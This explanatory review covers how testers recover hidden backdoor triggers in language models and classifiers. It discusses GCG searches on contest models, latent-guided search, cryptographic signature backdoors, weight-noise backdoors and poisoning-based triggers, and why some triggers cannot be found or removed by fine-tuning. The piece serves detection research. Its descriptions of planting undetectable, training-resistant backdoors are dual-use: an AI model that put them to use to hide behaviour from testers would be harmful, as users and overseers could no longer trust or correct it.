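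zxsimon's team used GCG on the Jane Street warm-up model after amplified weights had revealed the golden ratio. The search found two tokens, "(pi extraordinarily", that made the model recite the number, as well as working inputs of three, five and eight tokens. These inputs did less well in front of an ordinary question, so the team repeated the search with several questions at once. Two of the resulting strings also worked with new questions. None of these inputs was the planted string of digits, but almost anyone reading them would have guessed the subject.

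In this case, the weight comparison clearly helped to find a trigger, but only by revealing which behaviour the search should target.

The same procedure went wrong on the large models, where the team had no clear behaviour to aim at. They guessed that the three models were meant to repeat "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" respectively, and GCG found an input for each, mostly a jumble of unrelated words and code. The "ODE" guess was wrong, because the first model's planted behaviour was to play the Game of Life. Two controls had seemed to support the guesses. Searching for one model's word on another model worked much less well, and the team found no reliable triggers on the original DeepSeek-V3. But these results showed only that fine-tuning had made each word easier to produce in one model, which can happen without a backdoor for that word.

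Even when a tester knows the target behaviour, a search may find inputs that produce it but that the attacker did not plant. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes a contest in which entrants received the original weights, the backdoored weights and all 100 target outputs. Each output had ten planted triggers. The organisers revealed the triggers for 20 outputs, which left 800 to find. One working input for each of the other 80 outputs would have demonstrated every backdoor, which is enough for a tester who only wants to show that a model is unsafe. But those inputs would have matched at most a tenth of the missing triggers.

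Searches of this kind can also turn up words that favour the target answer for ordinary reasons, instead of the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, study language models that classify text, so the tester can try each class as the target. In one example, a small model judges film reviews, and the trigger "Tell me seriously." makes it call a negative review positive. The researchers added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and measured how far it moved the verdict. "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" 830th, because praise pushes any such model towards "positive".

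Their remedy is a penalty for tokens that make a negative review look like a positive one inside the model:

J = M + λ·C

M is the average probability of "negative" minus that of "positive" after adding the token. C is the cosine between the token's effect on an internal vector and the direction from negative to positive reviews. A lower J is better. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50·0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50·0.100 = 5.8. This moves "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th. Li and colleagues report recovering triggers accurately in several classification tasks. Open-ended text has no short list of possible answers to try, so the tester would first have to identify the hidden behaviour.

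### Two readings of the same weights

The first large Jane Street model is the most direct example of a weight comparison leading to a planted trigger. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the contestant took one query matrix from each of layers 3, 4 and 5 and translated its main singular direction into a list of tokens. Several tokens containing "O" or ".O" appeared in all three lists. The contestant gave the lists to Gemini, Google's chatbot, along with the model's replies to prompts based on them. After a few rounds, a small grid of dots and O's made the model work through the cells one by one and print the board's next state.

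The contestant then checked the result on the second large model and with slightly different prompts. The second model described the same grid as a diamond-like shape. On the first model, the behaviour disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the grid, or when a grid used X's instead of O's.

Another contestant, Kruger (2026), analysed the same model in much the same way in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* but reached a different answer. Kruger also saw many dots, O's and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters in the token lists, but dismissed them as noise and thought "October" was a better lead. With the system message "Current date: October 2025", the model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. The other months and years Kruger tried did not have this effect. In March 2026, Kruger claimed to have solved all three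 large models, but withdrew all three claims in May, after Jane Street published its answers. Kruger now attributes the "I hate you" replies to the base model's tendency to play along with a role.

Kruger's controls compared the suspect model's answers with and without the date. They showed that the date changed the answer, but not that someone had planted it as a trigger. Running the same pair of prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have tested whether the effect came from fine-tuning. Kruger had also run thousands of prompts, and a borderline request will sometimes switch between refusal and compliance by chance.

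According to Kruger, Jane Street listed this kind of weight analysis among three approaches that succeeded on the first model. The contest can't show how much analysing the weights helped, because the entrants differed in skill, time and computing power, and most did not solve the model by any method. Another public contest may provide more evidence. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven models, one of which has an undisclosed trigger sentence, and claims that all the published scanners its organisers could run on that model failed.

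### Guided and unguided search

The remaining question is whether locating a direction or latent makes it easier to find inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues come close to testing this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They assume that the tester knows the hidden behaviour and that the trigger is a subject or situation. Their simplest method calculates how moving the residual stream along each latent of a sparse autoencoder would change the probability of the known response on ordinary prompts. Latents that make the response more likely are clues to the trigger. A more elaborate method trains a sparse combination of latents to produce the response.

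Each of their toy backdoors made Llama 3.1 8B give one fixed reply. One model refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit. The top two latents concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another backdoor required the prompt to mention both fruit and snow sports. The simple method found the snow latents first, then the fruit latents after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

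Hua then built a model whose trigger Qin did not know. The highest-ranked latents included ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined the latents' subjects in different ways and identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic-sounding language. In the comments on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a team member says that getting from the latents' labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. With another model, Qin set off the behaviour with complaints about a stressful job in finance but did not identify the intended trigger concept.

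The methods failed on less artificial cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model to believe that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for what would make it warn against bananas. They found directions that produced the warning, but no latent for peanuts. On the unmodified Llama model, they tried to recover the subject, Mars, from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons. A latent related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers.

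One possible reason is that the features that detect a trigger can differ from those that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Other features could suppress the switch or cause it without the trigger. A search for inputs that activate one of these other features might find an ordinary request for French instead of the trigger.

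Qin and colleagues do not report an unguided search with the same number of prompts, and they list a simple test of single tokens as future work. Their latents also came from a dictionary for the base model, not from a comparison of two checkpoints. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues did compare checkpoints, but they only measured where the trigger ranked and did not run a full search. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of guided and unguided search. One could run GCG on the same backdoored models, starting either from random tokens or from the highest-ranked tokens in the weight difference, and count how many runs of the model each search needs to find a working trigger. The comparison should also include the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack*, since a search that starts from a weight-based lead could beat one that starts from random tokens and still be slower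 than extracting training data from the model.

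## When can a change be found but its trigger not?

Suppose somebody adds two lines to a program. The first computes a hash of whatever the user types, a 256-bit number that depends on every character. The second deletes the user's files if the hash matches a stored number. Anyone who compares the new version with the old one will see both lines, but to set off the deletion, they would need an input with the right hash. Good hash functions are one-way, meaning that they take microseconds to compute but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to an input. Guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or 4 × 10⁶⁰ years at a billion attempts a second.

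Someone reading the code can find the check, see what it does and delete it, but does not learn the key that passes it. The hash protects the key only if the key is hard to guess. A key made of two words from a list of 50,000 has 2.5 billion possibilities, and trying them all would take 2.5 seconds.

A rare condition is not necessarily one-way, because someone who can read the condition may be able to construct an input that meets it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a checksum added to a classifier. The checksum divides the numbers in the input into n groups and records whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. The backdoor activates only if all n results match n stored bits. If the attacker chose those bits at random, any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary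 testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor when n is 100. But a tester who can read the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. For instance, if the stored bits are 1, 0, 1 and an input gives 0, 0, 1, one flip in the first group is enough.

### A check that stays locked in plain view

Goldwasser and colleagues then replace the checksum with a digital signature. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. The matching public key lets anyone verify a signature, but not produce a valid one for a new message.

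In their running example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company's backdoored model h̃ divides each application into three parts. Most of it is w, one bit is y, and a stretch of unimportant digits is σ. If h is the honest model and vk is the public key, then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

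To get a loan approved, the company sets y to the verdict it wants, signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ.

The backdoored model contains the public key but not the signing key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the signing key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with a full description of the backdoored model. Such an input would have to contain a valid signature, so finding one would require forging a signature. The proof covers any classifier whose input has room for a signature, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist. A trusted reference model would help a tester find the added circuit, which the researchers do not try to hide, but it would not help the tester find an input that triggers it.

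A signature also protects the backdoor better than a hash does. Anyone who intercepts the input that passes the hash check can reuse it, whereas each signature works for only one message. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's models from those produced by an honest training procedure, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for a tester who can only run the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for one who can also read every weight. The signature backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

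The white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to create the hidden layer. Detecting this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, involving lattices in one version and sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) in the other. However, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so a tester who saw one input before and after the change could find the vector by subtraction and use it on other inputs.

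The tester in this setting has no earlier checkpoint. A second, honestly trained model would be a poor reference because its random features would differ everywhere. But if the tester had supplied the random numbers, comparing the hidden layers would expose the tampering.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, consider a tester who does know the original weights. They start with a trained image classifier and alter some columns in its final, fully connected layers. A column w_j becomes

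w̃_j = w_j + η_j + ξ_j·s

where η_j is random noise, s is a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, and ξ_j is a random strength. The trigger is a faint pattern that shifts the layer's input along s when the attacker adds it to an image. The clean model in the comparison has the noise but not the last term.

Subtracting the reference removes w_j and leaves either η_j + ξ_j·s or η_j alone. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem of deciding whether noise varies slightly more along some unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this if the extra variation is small enough. The tester can therefore find exactly which columns changed and still not know whether the change is harmless.

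Singular vectors do not help when the attacker keeps the hidden term weak enough. Suppose 64 columns of length 4,096 changed, the noise has a typical size of 1 per entry, and ξ_j has a typical size of 2. The hidden term then has a singular value of about 2·√64, or 16, while the largest singular value of the noise is about √4,096 + √64, or 72. If s has 64 nonzero coordinates, an exhaustive search would have to try about 10¹⁴² sets of coordinates.

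This guarantee describes what happens as the layers grow wider, and backdoors in the real models were sometimes easier to detect. For a ResNet-18 classifier of house numbers, the backdoor reduced average accuracy from 94.3 to 85.2 per cent, while noise alone left it unchanged. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images would often expose that backdoor. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points on average. If the publisher claimed that the file was an exact copy or an ordinary fine-tune of a reference checkpoint, a tester who had that checkpoint would also find the noise suspicious.

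*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of models. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this limit is about 1 per cent.

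Their backdoor is a secret vector z such that x and x + z give nearly the same output for every input x. It lets the attacker make two different inputs count as almost the same, which is a different harm from switching on a hidden behaviour with a phrase. Honest models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them efficiently, so finding one would not show that anyone tampered with the model.

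Khilar argues that undetectable backdoors must have unrecoverable triggers, because a tester who recovered a trigger could verify it and so detect the backdoor. This follows only if clean models have no inputs with the same effect. A backdoor with an unrecoverable trigger can still be detectable, since a tester can find the signature check by reading the weights and still be unable to trigger it.

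None of these theorems covers an ordinary fine-tune of a language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work that covers language models, using a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. They consider this approach far from practical, and even its honest models must contain programs obscured in this way.

### Can training examples install a one-way check?

The attackers in these theorems control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples cannot get the same protection.

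Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only by determining which examples receive the hidden response. The training examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor. Finally, training must be efficient, and the finished model must show the hidden behaviour on most new triggers and rarely on anything else. Now define

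h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where S is the set of labelled examples, Train(S) is the finished model, and B checks whether the hidden behaviour appears when that model receives x. This procedure starts with labelled examples and predicts V on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for V. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, this kind of training cannot install it. If the training does install V, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the condition.

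Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer "I HATE YOU" to a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 whenever

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

In the easy version, one secret weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one position in the list matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. In a smaller example with modulus 10, threshold 5 and weights (3, 7, 4), the input (2, 5, 1) gives 45 mod 10 = 5, which triggers the behaviour. Changing the first number to 4 gives 51 mod 10 = 1, which doesn't trigger it.

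Kaneko also trained a second copy of each base model, called the defender, to classify labelled inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the defender's accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The first two rows give the range across models, and the other rows give averages.

| Condition | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
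| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pattern of word choices | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These results support the claim that training on examples cannot install a condition that is too hard to learn. But in the hard version, the attacker's models classified their own training inputs with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, because they had memorized many of them. Kaneko does not count this as a successful backdoor because the models fail on new inputs. A memorized input might be enough for an attacker who needs to use the backdoor only once.

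The step from "learnable" to "reconstructible" is less useful to a tester who has only the two checkpoints, because it requires labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples. If one ordinary prompt in a billion is a trigger, a tester who labels 10,000 prompts will almost certainly find no triggers. The rule that best fits those labels is that nothing is a trigger, which is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary prompts but useless for finding the backdoor.

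Even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger condition only lets a tester check whether a given input is a trigger, without supplying one. A tester who knows the hidden behaviour can already check this by running the suspect model on the input. In the hash example, the two added lines are a perfect test for the key but do not produce it. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing the condition from finding an input that satisfies it, and proves results only about reconstruction.

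There is still some reason to expect the triggers of trained backdoors to be easier to recover than those of cryptographic ones. If every poisoned example contains "Quartz ledger:" in plain text, the model can lower its loss by responding directly to those tokens, and nothing in the examples encourages it to learn a hash instead. Khilar describes finding trigger tokens in the reader weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's method uses no labelled triggers, so its success is evidence about a question that Kaneko leaves open. That success doesn't guarantee that the method will find other triggers, since an attacker can train against Khilar's score.

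Kaneko's argument also does not apply if the attacker edits the weights directly, as in the Lazarus technique. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights this way. A tester who receives only the finished checkpoint may not know how the attacker made it.

### When the trigger is a set of inputs

A trigger that is a topic, a date or a combination of circumstances covers many inputs. A backdoor triggered by classical music responds to many different questions, and one triggered by dates after 2025 could respond to any prompt that mentions a later year. A prompt is more likely to meet broad conditions like these by chance than to contain a long random string.

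Triggers that combine several conditions are harder to find because the possibilities multiply. Suppose a backdoor needs a particular profession, subject and country in the same prompt, and the tester has lists of 1,000 professions, 1,000 subjects and 50 countries. There are 50 million combinations to test. Testing each item separately takes only 2,050 prompts, but it would miss the backdoor because no prompt would contain all three.

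Kaneko tested simple combinations, in which between one and ten fixed strings all had to appear in the prompt. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed likely triggers, and Kaneko labelled them by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, a defender trained on these labels needed no more examples than one trained on the true labels. For three to eight strings, the first defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search had an important advantage because the hidden response, "I HATE YOU", was known in advance.

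When a trigger is broad, it is unclear what recovering it exactly would mean. If an attacker trains a model on questions about Bach, Mozart and Brahms, the intended trigger could be those three composers, German-speaking composers or classical music in general. All three could produce the same training examples and therefore the same weights. The model may also respond to a set of inputs that matches none of them. A tester can try to find out which inputs trigger the behavior, but cannot determine from the weights alone which trigger the attacker intended.

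Khilar concludes that recovering the exact trigger string may also be ill-posed, meaning it has no single correct answer, because close variants probably work too. Khilar therefore calls the output of the weight analysis a "trigger-equivalent token". This token is only a lead towards a trigger-equivalent input, since one token may not be enough to set off the backdoor.

A tester can define a trigger-equivalent input by how often the behaviour b appears in each model's answers:

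P_S(b | x) ≥ c and P_R(b | x) ≤ ε

Here P_S and P_R are the probabilities of the behaviour in the suspect and the reference after input x. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the input must produce the behaviour at least half the time in the suspect and at most 1 per cent of the time in the reference. The limit on the reference excludes requests such as "Write 'I hate you'", which a clean model might also follow. If the behaviour never appears in 300 independent answers from the reference, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate there is below 1 per cent. An input that meets both conditions is enough to demonstrate the hidden behaviour.

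### Why other triggers may remain

A model can contain several backdoors, and finding a trigger for one reveals little about the others. The 2023 Trojan detection contest had ten triggers per output. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods found roughly one planted trigger in six (a recall of about 0.16), about as many as a simple baseline that sampled sentences at random.

A single backdoor can also have more triggers than anyone could list. Kaneko points out that if the defender blocks each trigger as it appears, an attacker who knows the condition can keep producing new ones. With the signature backdoor, even thousands of known triggers would not help the defender predict the next one. But a defender who has found the check in the weights can run it on every input and reject any that pass, without knowing the signing key.

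Failing to find more triggers is weak evidence that none exist. If a million randomly chosen ordinary prompts never produce the behaviour, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts would. That bound does not apply to a prompt that an attacker has written to set off the behaviour. Finding the same trigger in repeated searches is also weak evidence that there are no others, because a search method tends to find the easiest triggers each time.

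Further training may not remove the remaining triggers. In typical versions of the signature backdoor, the check gives the same output for every input without a valid signature, so ordinary training data produces no gradient to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can have this kind of protection. The attacker combines three copies of the network by majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only one vote, so the gradient is zero for every weight.

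In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the training data cut one backdoor's success rate from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent but left two others at 99 per cent or more. Replacing all the suspect checkpoint's weights with those of a clean reference would remove every backdoor absent from the reference, along with any useful fine-tuning. After a partial repair, retesting the known trigger shows only whether that trigger still works.
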